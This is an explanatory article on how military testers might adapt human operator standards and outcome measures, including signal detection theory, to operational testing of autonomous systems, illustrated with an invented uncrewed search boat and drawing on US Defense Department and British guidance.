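# Using human operator performance measures to test autonomous systems

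## What does an operational test measure when a person runs the system?

Operational testing is field testing under realistic conditions, with typical users, to find out whether a system helps them accomplish a mission. Armed forces do it before committing to buy a ship or a radar in quantity. Since people run the equipment during the test, many of the measures describe their work, such as what the lookout noticed, how hard the pilot had to concentrate, and how long the crew took. An autonomous system, roughly a machine that makes its own decisions during the mission, removes the operator or moves them to a desk elsewhere. Testers then have to work out which of the many measures and pass marks developed for human operators still mean the same thing.

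### From the specification to the field

Section 139 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, which establishes a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Department of Defense, defines operational test and evaluation as the field test of weapons, equipment or munitions under realistic combat conditions, plus the evaluation of the results. The purpose is to determine their effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". Because the law specifies typical users, a rifle could fail such a test if an ordinary recruit cannot clear a jam, even if an expert can clear it in four seconds.

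The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes developmental testing as work that runs throughout acquisition, helps engineers with the design and verifies that the system meets its technical specifications, from single components up to the integration of hardware and software. It describes operational testing as focused on tactics and operating concepts. For example, a developmental test of a marine radar might establish that it detects a steel buoy at eight nautical miles on an instrumented range. An operational test would measure whether a watchkeeper in the sixth hour of a shift notices the echo, decides that it is a buoy and tells somebody.

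Congress also separated responsibility for developmental and operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is independent of the officials who buy equipment, and may advise on developmental testing but may have no other responsibility for it. In practice the two kinds of testing overlap, because planners try to include typical users, realistic threats and whole missions in developmental tests, so that problems appear while a redesign is still affordable. *Mission Focused Evaluation*, guidance from the Director's office, encourages this but adds that it does not remove the need for the operational test.

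Pentagon policy strictly limits who may take part in an operational test. According to *Operational Testing*, a digest of that policy from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), typical users or units operate and maintain the system under conditions that simulate combat stress, and computer modelling alone cannot replace the initial operational test. For systems under the Director's oversight, the manufacturer's employees may take part only to the extent that they will do the same job when the system deploys in combat. This is probably because an engineer who has spent three years on a radar knows which readings to ignore, so a test with that engineer at the screen would overstate how well the radar will perform in the fleet. For software, the policy counts typical users doing their ordinary work as part of what makes a system representative of production, along with the code and computers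 that the navy or army will field.

### Effectiveness and suitability

One of the two verdicts from an operational test is operational effectiveness, which is how far a system supports accomplishing the mission "when used by representative operators in the intended environment". The DOT&E guidance, which contains this phrase, explains that the definition accounts for the interplay of the system, its operators and the systems that support it. Any statement of a piece of equipment's effectiveness must therefore include who used it. The requirements document alone is not enough to determine effectiveness, because the evaluation is not limited to the specifications in it.

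The Department of Defense's more recent *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can execute and support its missions in environments where enemies, other traffic and regulations hinder it. The definition no longer mentions the representative operator, although the instruction still requires trained operators and typical military users in the test. The tester now grades the unit, people and equipment together. The change is larger for an uncrewed vehicle than for a crewed one, because an uncrewed vehicle may have no operator but still belongs to a unit, whose members launch it, assign it a task and read what it sends back.

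Operational suitability is how well a unit can keep the system in use in the field. The instruction's considerations include reliability, maintainability, transportability, safety, manpower, the human interface and training requirements. Much of what testers learn about the operator falls under suitability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), on test planning, puts mission performance under effectiveness and puts workload, usability, situation awareness and the user's trust in the system under suitability. Workload is the demand that a task makes on the person doing it. Usability is how easily a person can learn and operate the equipment. Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is happening nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

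The effectiveness and suitability results can differ. A crew may complete its mission while close to exhaustion, which is a good result for effectiveness but a suitability warning about the next mission.

### A search boat with a crew

An invented example shows the layers of measurement in an operational test. A navy has bought a patrol boat with a crew of five. Its mission is to search a square of sea ten nautical miles on a side and report the position of every contact, meaning any vessel or floating object. The test team puts out 20 contacts, including skiffs, rafts and half-sunk barrels, without telling the crew how many there are or where. The crew has eight hours, and the boat passes if they correctly report at least 16 contacts. They correctly report 17 contacts, report three others that do not exist, and finish in seven hours.

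Those figures describe the mission outcome. A National Academies glossary defines a "measure of effectiveness" as a score of how well a task went, without specifying who or what did the task.

The test also measures task performance, which is how well people did the separate pieces of work that produced the outcome. Examples are how far away the barrel was when the lookout first saw it, how long the watchkeeper took to get from a radar echo to a decision to report, and whether the helmsman held the planned track. These scores mostly serve to explain the outcome. If the three missed contacts all lay in a western strip and the helmsman steered too far from it, retraining the lookouts would not help much.

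Measures of operator state differ from other measures because they describe a person. In the sixth hour, the radar watchkeeper rates the workload on a numbered scale, and an observer covers the chart and asks the officer in charge where the last four contacts were. Some scores that seem to describe the machine also partly describe the person using it. Pilots rate aircraft on standard scales, but Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) points out that these scales evaluate the human-machine team. The pilot's skill, alertness and strength influence the rating, and so do judgment and creativity when something unforeseen happens. The magazine also reports that nobody had yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI systems. If the helmsman of the patrol boat rates its handling, that rating also depends on both the boat and the helmsman.

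The remaining layer is the crew's qualification, which the test team does not measure during the test. Every member of the crew had already met a proficiency standard, the level of performance that a person must show to qualify for a task. Suppose that each lookout had to name 18 of 20 silhouettes correctly at dusk. The Department of Defense instruction requires trained operators, so the test result of 17 out of 20 describes how the boat performs with a qualified crew. The test could be narrow because the testers already knew something about the crew. During those seven hours, no one checked whether the crew would stop for a swimmer in trouble or give way to a ferry, because training and ordinary human sense seemed to cover both.

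### The same mission without a crew

Now the navy gives an uncrewed boat the same mission, with the same square of sea, 20 contacts and eight hours. If someone ashore steers the boat by radio and watches its cameras, it is uncrewed but not autonomous. That person is the operator, the one who controls the system during the mission, and all the layers above apply to them with little change. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, reserves the term "autonomous system" for systems with "the authority to make decisions independently without human intervention". An autopilot lacks that authority because it keeps a heading that somebody chose, while an autonomous search boat chooses the heading, decides whether a grey shape is a barrel or a wave, and sends the report.

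An autonomous system does not have to use machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as a means of doing the task, so a system that runs on complex hand-written rules can qualify. This distinction affects what testers measure. According to the guidebook, an autonomous system needs evaluation in its mission, with the emphasis on measures of effectiveness, whereas testers evaluate the AI's contribution mainly through measures of performance. For example, they could score the boat's image classifier on ten thousand photographs of barrels before anyone mounts a camera on the hull. That score would be useful, but it would not measure how well the boat carries out its mission.

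People seldom disappear from the mission altogether. The guidebook distinguishes three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person must approve or reject. The boat flags a shape, and someone ashore decides whether it becomes a report.
- With a human on the loop, the boat sends its reports without waiting. A supervisor, someone who assigns tasks to the boat or watches it without controlling it continuously, steps in when something looks wrong.
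- With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees the decisions. The boat goes beyond radio range, searches, and delivers its list of contacts when it returns.

On a strict reading of the manual's definition, a boat that has to wait for approval is not autonomous in its reporting, though it may be fully autonomous in its steering. It is probably safer to apply these labels to particular decisions than to whole vehicles. The labels can also change during a mission. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, signals for a remote operator to take it through the single open lane, and then resumes driving itself. Testers therefore have to examine such a system with and without people, during handovers, and when a person should intervene but does not. If the search boat has a supervisor for three hours and loses its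 radio link in the fourth, its total of contacts found combines supervised and unsupervised work.

The rule that restricts the manufacturer's staff fits poorly with a boat like this, because the boat's software makes decisions that a typical user used to make. The manufacturer's engineers may well have written that software, in which case the test measures their judgment about what a barrel looks like, even though they are absent. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar shift in safety, where responsibility and risk move from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

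### Measure, pass mark and conclusion

"The boat passed" combines a measure (the number of contacts correctly reported), a pass mark (16 out of 20) and a conclusion (that this boat, with a crew like this one, is fit to search waters like these). Test planners already have reason to record these separately, because the Department of Defense manual on test planning requires them to align each acquisition decision with the measures that bear on it and the criteria the system must meet before the programme moves on. For programmes under oversight, the conclusion has a set form. According to the DAU digest, the Director reports to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat.

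Suppose that the uncrewed boat also reports 17 of the 20 contacts in seven hours. The measure transfers easily, since a correctly reported contact is the same achievement whether a crew or a machine reports it. The pass mark of 16 may not transfer as well. Perhaps the navy chose it because it always sends two boats. If two crews each miss a fifth of the contacts, independently of one another, together they will miss about one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Two copies of the same software may well miss the same contacts, in which case the second boat adds very little. A pass mark of 80 percent, though sensible for crews, may therefore be too low for the machines.

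Even when the measure and the pass mark are both valid, the conclusion drawn from them can be wrong. If a crew passes on a clear day, testers can reasonably expect it to manage in drizzle and to stop for the swimmer, because the crew is qualified. The uncrewed boat's 17 contacts are evidence only of how it handles objects of that kind in that weather, so they provide no evidence that it would stop for the swimmer.

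Measures of operator state, such as workload, do not transfer to an uncrewed boat because nobody is aboard to rate them. The Department of Defense manual on autonomous systems includes workload among its measures, but there it means how much work the system can handle. That is useful to know, but it is a measure of capacity, so a pass mark that navies set for tolerable strain on a watchkeeper cannot be applied to it. When a measure does not transfer, neither does its pass mark. Even when the measure does transfer, the old pass mark may not, and both may transfer without supporting the conclusion that people used to draw from them.

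## Why use human operator standards to judge an autonomous system?

The navy with the uncrewed search boat still needs a pass mark. It set its old one, 16 contacts out of 20, for crews, and it has no comparable history with machines. An obvious starting point is the standards its lookouts and watchkeepers already had to meet.

### The case for borrowing a standard

A navy that replaces its lookouts with an autonomous boat already knows a great deal about the lookouts' job. It has ship silhouettes for testing them, instructors, and years of examination results, and its officers have a fair idea of how far to trust a lookout who barely passed. It knows much less about the boat, for which it has only the manufacturer's figures and whatever the test team can collect in a few weeks.

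Testers have traditionally measured military equipment by physical properties such as weight, speed, range and explosive force. They have no such history of measuring a system's perception, reasoning, planning or coordination, as Middleton (2021) points out in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, a paper written for the STAT Center of Excellence, which helps military programmes design tests. The existing measures of these abilities were for people. On this account, a tester who wants to score how well an autonomous boat detects objects can adapt a measure used for human lookouts or invent one with no track record.

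A commander who can send either a crew or an uncrewed boat also needs to know which will find more contacts. If good crews find 17 of the 20 contacts and the navy rejects a boat that finds 18 because it had hoped for 19, it will keep sending crews and miss more contacts. This argument depends on a crew being available, however. If the water is mined and the navy would not send anyone, the alternative to the boat is no search, and a boat that finds 12 contacts may be well worth having.

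Familiar standards also matter to the people who have to work with the machine. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed software that easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights, then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers in simulation led the test pilots to shut the software off. A standard drawn from pilot training would probably have revealed the problem before the first flight, but it might also have penalised a better way to fight.

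Some experts doubt that existing methods can be extended to autonomous systems. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which concluded in 2021 that "an entirely new type of T&E [test and evaluation] will be needed". Wallin's CNAS report, *Safe and Effective* (2025), recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because a good technical score may not correspond to good performance in the field. Human standards at least come from the field, so they are a reasonable starting point for those discussions.

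### What the Pentagon's guidebook recommends

Under "Human Performance Standards", the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends that testers take measures of performance, suitability and effectiveness from established training and proficiency standards. Proficiency standards, such as the lookout's 18 silhouettes out of 20, provide a baseline for the machine in similar missions. Task performance metrics, such as the time from a radar echo to a report, show how well people do the main parts of the work. Suitability measures show whether people can complete their tasks in operational conditions, which helps testers decide how reliable the machine needs to be.

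A programme would set baselines from existing standards and choose task scores on which the machine should equal or beat people. It would also keep assessing operators as the mission changes, and tie the standards to realistic training scenarios. According to the guidebook, the main benefit is more insight into the system's perception, decision-making, learning, teaming and control. Testers would also find gaps early enough for engineers to adjust the system or for instructors to adjust the training. These expectations are reasonable, but the guidebook's section gives no worked example or results from a programme that tried the method.

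Some of the advice applies more to people than to machines. Continuously assessing operators' skills would reveal a good deal about the supervisor ashore but little about an uncrewed boat. The guidebook also lists confirming that operators are ready to manage autonomous systems as one use of human standards. A test plan therefore has to specify whether each standard applies to the machine or to the person supervising it.

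The guidebook also switches freely between proficiency standards and human baselines, which can differ widely. A standard is only a minimum, while a baseline is what people actually achieve. Suppose serving lookouts identify an average of 19.6 silhouettes out of 20. A boat that identifies 18 meets the standard but makes five times as many errors as the average lookout (2 versus 0.4). The baseline could also fall below the standard if tired lookouts at sea do much worse than they did in the examination.

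The guidebook gives three warnings of its own:

- The method assumes that human standards exist and are relevant, "which may not always be the case". No navy has a qualification for one person who steers 30 boats at once.
- Some standards are subjective and need an expert to interpret them, so the results may be inconsistent. An instructor can grade "good seamanship" in a trainee, but two instructors may disagree about what it would mean for software.
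- Human measures may be hard to adapt to new or fast-changing capabilities. A lookout's search pattern, for example, makes little sense for a boat with cameras pointing in every direction.

The guidebook recommends applying human performance standards but gives no procedure for doing so. The tools were still in development when it came out and are planned for a future update. Test teams are also free to ignore the recommendation, since the guidebook is not a directive and notes that its data-analysis practices may not suit every programme.

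The guidebook also advises against basing requirements on how people do a task, because the best way for a machine to do it may be very different. Testers can follow this advice and still use human operator standards if they borrow only the result that people achieve. For example, a requirement to report a raft within two minutes of its coming into view could apply to an autonomous boat as well as to a human lookout, but a requirement to sweep the horizon from left to right with binoculars should apply only to the lookout. Many proficiency standards mix results with methods, since instructors teach a method and then examine trainees on it, so testers would have to go through the standards line by line to separate them.

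### What the manual requires of operational testers

The guidebook mainly covers developmental testing. For operational testing, the Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, took effect on December 9, 2024, and its requirements do not include a human baseline. In addition to the usual measures of effectiveness and suitability, operational testers must evaluate:

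- how well the system follows the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable;
- the system's safety and security, and how far people can interpret its decisions;
- how often it does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does tasks that nobody intended, and how quickly it responds;
- whether users can predict its actions, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

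The manual even calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, but these are meant to show how well people work with the system, not how well they would do the job without it.

The manual takes its pass marks from the programme's requirements, and describes developers retraining a model until it meets them. Operational testers then use independent test data that the developers have never seen and that includes unfamiliar examples. This rule could disqualify an examination borrowed from human operators. If the developers had trained the boat's image classifier on the navy's silhouette cards, a score of 20 out of 20 on those cards would not count as independent evidence, even though the navy had used them for years to examine lookouts.

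The manual allows a programme to write a human baseline into its requirements, but a programme could also satisfy the manual without considering one. With a baseline, a navy could require the boat to find at least as many contacts as the average qualified crew, and the testers would then have to measure crews as well as the boat.

The manual also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, until test procedures for them mature. Suppose that the search boat has a classifier that learned from labelled photographs and a route planner that learned by practising thousands of simulated searches. The manual covers the classifier but not the planner, even though a comparison with an officer would be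 most useful for the planner, because it takes over the officer's judgment. Despite excluding generative AI, the manual requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The manual was still in its original form in July 2026, so the exclusions remained in force. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed department's manuals, showed the December 2024 date and no change number. Fairly frequent expansions of the guidebook were planned, but in April 2026 the page of the office that produced it, the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, carried no new updates or announcements.

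The Pentagon's operational testing office changed much more than its manual. In a May 2025 memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut functions that an internal review had called redundant, non-essential or not required by law. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

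This matters for human baselines because neither document requires them. A programme is most likely to adopt one if someone experienced suggests it while the test plan is still a draft, and the office now has fewer people to do that. Amy Henninger has been Director since March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation* reports that she favoured integrating developmental with operational testing. She may bring the two closer together, in which case the guidebook's advice on human standards could reach operational tests too.

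The manual also depends on other offices that are changing or understaffed. It makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing AI. That officer's organisation has been renamed, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that experts were urging it to publish as much about its work as it used to. The manual's five principles concern responsible use of AI, and the office that oversees this had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

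### Writing down what the operator knew

The manual takes its pass marks from the requirements, so much depends on who writes those and how. For a crewed boat, the navy could write "search the square and report every contact" without adding that the crew should steer around fishing nets, or that a barrel that has drifted half a mile since noon is still the same barrel. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that concepts of operations, the documents that describe how a force will use a system, traditionally leave out many such assumptions because people can infer them. For an autonomous system, somebody has to write them down for both the designers and the testers. According to Middleton, the judgment and tactics that the operator used to bring now have to be part of the system.

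Middleton works through an invented example, an uncrewed ground vehicle that travels with crewed ones, warns them of threats and jams enemy electronics. A first attempt at a requirement might be that the vehicle "maintain assigned formation position for 95% of maneuver operations". Middleton rejects this as too vague for a specification and replaces it with a set of rules, including these:

- Stay 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle, and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead of it or behind it.
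- Start and stop within 10 seconds of that vehicle.
- Match its speed to within 5 metres per second and its direction to within 10 degrees.
- When out of position, start moving back within 10 seconds, at more than 10 metres per second, and send a message that explains why.

The new version is much easier to test, but it still has gaps that a driver would fill without thinking. If a mine disables the nearest friendly vehicle, the uncrewed one must also stop within 10 seconds, perhaps in the same minefield. Two of the rules can also conflict. When the friendly vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second, the speed-matching rule limits the uncrewed one to 7, but the rule for regaining position requires more than 10, and the list doesn't rank the two rules. The guidebook describes the same kind of conflict for a robot arm that must not touch any object but must also pick up a tool.

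Middleton's jamming requirement shows how many small decisions an operator used to make. The vague version calls for "adequate" jamming of "priority" threats with as little power as possible. The detailed version requires the vehicle to start jamming when friendly forces come within 130 percent of a threat's stated range, and to handle at least four threats at once, ranked by a table. Threats that already have friendly forces in range come first, regardless of their rank in the table, and orders from friendly forces override both rules.

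Middleton does not explain how a programme should choose numbers like these. Observing skilled operators is one plausible way. Human performance would then shape the requirement itself, before anyone used that performance as a pass mark. But the numbers could reflect human limits as well as skill. If drivers stay within 800 metres of one another because they cannot see farther through dust, that limit may be pointless for a vehicle that receives everyone's position by radio.

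A measure designed for human operators would usually need extra records before testers could use it to explain an autonomous system's failure. Middleton criticises the percentage of mission time spent in formation, because it does not show how far out of position the vehicle was or why. A tester could ask a human driver what happened. For an uncrewed vehicle, Middleton recommends continuous records of its actual spacing, the spacing it perceived and its safety warnings. If the actual and perceived distances differ, the developers need to improve the vehicle's perception. If they agree and the vehicle was avoiding a real obstacle, it may have been working as intended.

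A programme that borrows a human standard still has to write down separately the common sense that the standard assumes. One examination can replace pages of rules because the examiner can take a qualified person's judgment for granted, as with the search boat's crew. The rejected formation requirement, 95 percent of the time in position, would be adequate for examining a human driver. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports the Pentagon's testing office, warns that testers will now have to check explicitly for failures that human training and common sense used to prevent.

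### British guidance

The British approach puts less emphasis on the human operator as a standard. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, is a directive on AI across the British armed forces and the ministry. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, it calls for AI systems to perform reliably within their operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed them for, and for continuous monitoring of their performance. For the search boat, the domain might be daylight, waves below two metres and no ice. A lookout's certificate doesn't list such conditions, because the navy expects a lookout to cope with ice or to report that they cannot.

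AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice 22*, a card in a discussion tool developed with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, measures suitable reliability against mission-critical requirements. Another card, *Principles into Practice 17*, uses the term "qualified" for people, since JSP 936 requires suitably qualified personnel to work with AI systems. For reliability thresholds, the tool refers users to a library of use cases in the second part of JSP 936, which *Supporting Resources 2* lists as unavailable to the public. The public therefore cannot check whether any of those thresholds are based on human performance.

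The British and American approaches may differ less in practice than on paper. A British programme could require the boat to find 85 percent of contacts in waves below two metres, and it could have set that figure by measuring how many contacts human crews found in the same conditions. The pass mark would then include the wave limit from the start, whereas a tester who used the standard for certifying lookouts would have to remember to add it.

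## Which measures carry over because they score only the result?

Outcome measures, such as contacts correctly reported, time taken and position errors, score only the result, so they are the easiest to transfer from a crewed boat to an autonomous one. But scores with the same name can mean different things, and even a fair comparison of results leaves out much that the navy would want to know.

### What has to match

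Both boats should look for the same kinds of object, in the same amount of time, under the same instructions about what to report. A crew told to report only what it is sure of will probably find fewer contacts than an autonomous boat that reports every doubtful shape, even if the crew sees better.

The human crew and the autonomous system also need the same environment, and testing them on the same afternoon does not guarantee that. Tests often use stand-ins for things the testers cannot get. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a testing roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of American F-35 fighters playing the part of enemy stealth aircraft. A human pilot can easily pretend that they are hostile, but an autonomous fighter that ignores them may have malfunctioned or may have correctly recognised them as friendly. Similarly, the navy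 might tow a plywood frame to represent a skiff. A briefed crew would report a skiff, while an autonomous boat's classifier might correctly report plywood.

The system boundary, meaning the people and equipment the navy is testing, also has to match. If an officer ashore discards the autonomous boat's doubtful reports before the testers count them, the score measures the boat and the officer together. The period being timed has to match too. A crew's seven hours might start when it leaves the harbour, while an uncrewed boat's might start when it enters the square, after two technicians have spent an hour loading its charts.

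Finally, every outcome score depends on ground truth, an independent record of what was really there. Porter and colleagues write that testers often fail to record it well enough, particularly in operational tests that last for days. In their example, a system reports a tank in some trees at 1:09 p.m., and the testers can score the report only if they know where every tank on the range was at that minute. At sea, testers would need a tracker on every object. A barrel that drifts at half a knot moves four nautical miles in an eight-hour search, so if the testers know only where they dropped it, a correct report in the afternoon will look like a mistake. They also need to know about objects they did not put there. If a boat reports a lost fishing float that is not on the list of 20 contacts, they may score the correct report as a false alarm.

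Some outcomes have no agreed ground truth. Porter and colleagues urge extreme caution where ground truth is subjective, such as how much collateral damage is acceptable. Testers can measure how many metres of room the search boat gave a ferry and compare that with the room a crew gave, but whether it was enough is a judgment on which two captains might disagree.

### Finding more by reporting more

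Even when all four conditions hold, the number of contacts found can be misleading. Signal detection theory is the standard tool for understanding why. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s to describe how well an observer picks out a signal from background noise.

Suppose the navy sends a crewed boat and an autonomous one on five night searches each. The testers divide the square into 100 cells, one nautical mile on a side, and put each of the 20 contacts in its own cell, leaving 80 empty. Each boat reports each cell as empty or containing a contact. Over five searches, that makes 100 cells with a contact and 400 without.

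A report of a real contact is a hit, and a failure to report one is a miss. A report from an empty cell is a false alarm. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of cells with contacts, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of empty cells. The invented results look like this:

| | Crew | Autonomous boat |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 contacts | 84 | 93 |
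| False alarms, out of 400 empty cells | 64 | 124 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 31% |
| Share of reports that were right | 57% | 43% |
| Share of all cells judged correctly | 84% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |

Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell a contact from empty water. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. For the crew, d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or 1.98. For the autonomous boat it is 1.48 − (−0.50), which is also 1.98.

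The formula assumes that each cell produces evidence of some strength, which could be a watchkeeper's impression or a classifier's score. Empty cells produce some evidence too, because a wave can look like a barrel. The strength follows one bell curve for empty cells and another, equally wide but centered on a higher value, for cells with contacts. d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations.

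The observer also has a decision threshold, the strength of evidence at which it makes a report. If the curve for empty cells peaks at 0 and the curve for contacts at 2, the crew's threshold is about 1.0 and the autonomous boat's is about 0.5. Moving the threshold changes both rates but does not change d′. If the crew had orders to report anything doubtful and lowered its threshold to 0.5, the theory predicts that it too would score 93 percent hits and 31 percent false alarms. If the navy raised the autonomous boat's threshold to 1.5, false alarms would drop to 7 percent, but hits would also drop, to 69 percent.

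The autonomous boat finds an average of 18.6 contacts per search and the crew finds 16.8, so both clear the pass mark of 16. The boat finds more only because it reports contacts more readily, but a navy that looked only at hits would conclude that it detects them better. The navy might then retire its crews to get an improvement it could have had by ordering them to report more readily.

The lower threshold may still be the right one. It adds 1.8 contacts and 12 false alarms per search, so it is worth using if missing a contact is at least seven times as bad as chasing a false report. Missing a raft with people in it is surely that bad, but missing a stray barrel probably isn't. The navy should make this choice, and it can make the same one for a crew or a machine.

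The hit rate can also hide a difference in sensitivity. In the original daylight trial, the crew reported 17 of the 20 contacts, a hit rate of 85 percent, and three contacts that did not exist. If the false reports came from three of the 80 empty cells, the false-alarm rate was just under 4 percent and d′ was about 2.8. The crew was much better at telling barrels from waves than it was at night, even though the hit rate was almost the same. One search with 20 contacts gives only a rough estimate.

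The Department of Defense manual on autonomous systems requires test strategies to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. It defines accuracy as the percentage of classifications that are correct, precision as the share of positive reports that are correct, and recall (also called the hit rate) as the share of real cases that the system identifies. In the example, the autonomous boat scores higher than the crew on recall but lower on precision and accuracy. A tester with all three measures would notice the boat's extra false alarms, but might well conclude that it sees worse than the crew when the two differ only in their thresholds.

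### How common are the targets?

Accuracy and precision also depend on how often the target is present. Porter and colleagues describe a system that moves ahead of troops and declares whether a route is mined. In a test with 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones, it correctly identifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones. A naive analyst would report 97 percent accuracy. But if only one route in ten were mined in the field, then out of 1,000 routes the system would correctly flag 99 of the 100 mined ones and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 clear ones, so a warning would be right 69 percent of the time. If one route in a hundred were mined, that figure would fall to 17 percent.

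The roadmap calls these last two figures the system's accuracy, but in the manual's terms they are its precision. Its overall accuracy would stay at about 95 percent in both cases. The troops would probably also want to know how often a route that the system declares clear is mined. With one route in ten mined, that would be about one in every 850 routes declared clear. All these figures are for one system with a single d′.

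Human and machine scores often come from different tests. If lookouts were tested on pictures, half of which contained a boat, and the autonomous system searched a nearly empty sea, their precision scores are not comparable because the base rate, the proportion of cases with something to find, was different. Hit and false-alarm rates transfer better, but only if the difference in base rate has not changed anyone's behaviour. People who see very few targets may become less ready to report one. Where the base rate is unknown or volatile, Porter and colleagues suggest calculating results for a range of base rates.

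The formula for sensitivity, d′, assumes two bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold, but testers can correct for this by comparing the observers at several thresholds. For the autonomous boat, they can run the recorded images through the classifier again with different settings. Crews could mark each report as certain, probable or possible, and the testers could count the hits and false alarms at each level of confidence.

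Many reports also have more than two possible answers. A boat that reports "floating object" when it sees a life raft is correct, but not precise enough for a rescue. Porter and colleagues point out that some errors can matter much more than others, since mistaking an ally for an enemy is worse on most missions than mistaking a man for a woman. Signal detection theory has versions that handle several categories, but they are less familiar and less thoroughly researched. For the search boat, it might be enough to score "something is there" and "it is a raft" separately.

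### Three kinds of decision behind one score

Signal detection theory deals with a single kind of decision, whether something is there. Porter and colleagues distinguish three kinds that an autonomous system may make:

- Executive decisions set goals, including smaller goals along the way and limits on how to reach them. The search boat decides to finish the western strip before dark and to stay out of the ferry lane.
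- Perceptual decisions define the current situation. The boat decides that a grey shape is a barrel.
- Procedural decisions choose the next action. The boat slows down and turns to port.

A system can make one kind of decision and leave the others to its designers or other people. By this definition, even a simple landmine makes a perceptual decision, because it detects whether something has stepped on it, but the people who laid it set its only goal. The roadmap describes procedural decisions as the easiest to test, because the test is whether the system achieves its goal, such as whether an autopilot holds its altitude.

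The count of contacts found mixes all three kinds. Suppose two autonomous boats each report about 16 contacts out of 20. The first searched the whole square and recognised 79 percent of what it passed. The second searched only 85 percent of the square but recognised 93 percent of what it passed (0.85 × 0.93 = 0.79). The first boat needs a better classifier and the second needs a better route planner, but a tester couldn't tell that from the score.

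*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same institute, describes the problem in general terms. When a machine fails to respond properly, testers do not know in advance whether the fault lies in its perception, reasoning or choice of action, or whether a sensor broke. With people, we tend to skip the perceptual stage and say that the lookout "saw" a barrel. A machine has to decide whether a signal is an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are, and it can go wrong at each step.

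Their examples are road accidents that were then under investigation. In separate incidents, two Teslas on Autopilot each ran into the back of a stationary fire truck at 60 miles per hour. An Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Sparrow and colleagues asked whether the causes were hardware failures, software defects or deliberate design choices, and whether a better design was possible if the cars had worked as designed. No one could answer these questions from the known outcomes alone.

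They conclude that mission-level scores and black-box tests, which check only a system's inputs and outputs, cannot establish that its decisions are dependable. A complex autonomous system has too many combinations of inputs, memory, missions and possible actions for anyone to test even a representative sample. Ordinary tests are adequate for some machines that make decisions, such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a simple threshold on one well-understood sensor.

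A successful search can be as hard to interpret as a failed one, because a sound plan sometimes misses contacts and a bad plan sometimes finds them all when the current has swept them into one corner. If the navy expects the next search to go as well as the last, it needs to know whether the last one succeeded because of its plan or by luck.

A navy could usually find out why a crew chose its goals by asking. According to Porter and colleagues, expert evaluators who certify officers in military tactics look at how a student understood the problem and whether the reasoning was sound, because the criteria they can observe directly are not reliable enough on their own. So the outcome score was never the whole basis for trusting an officer's choice of goals. If a navy applies that score to an autonomous boat without the questioning, it is using only part of the old test.

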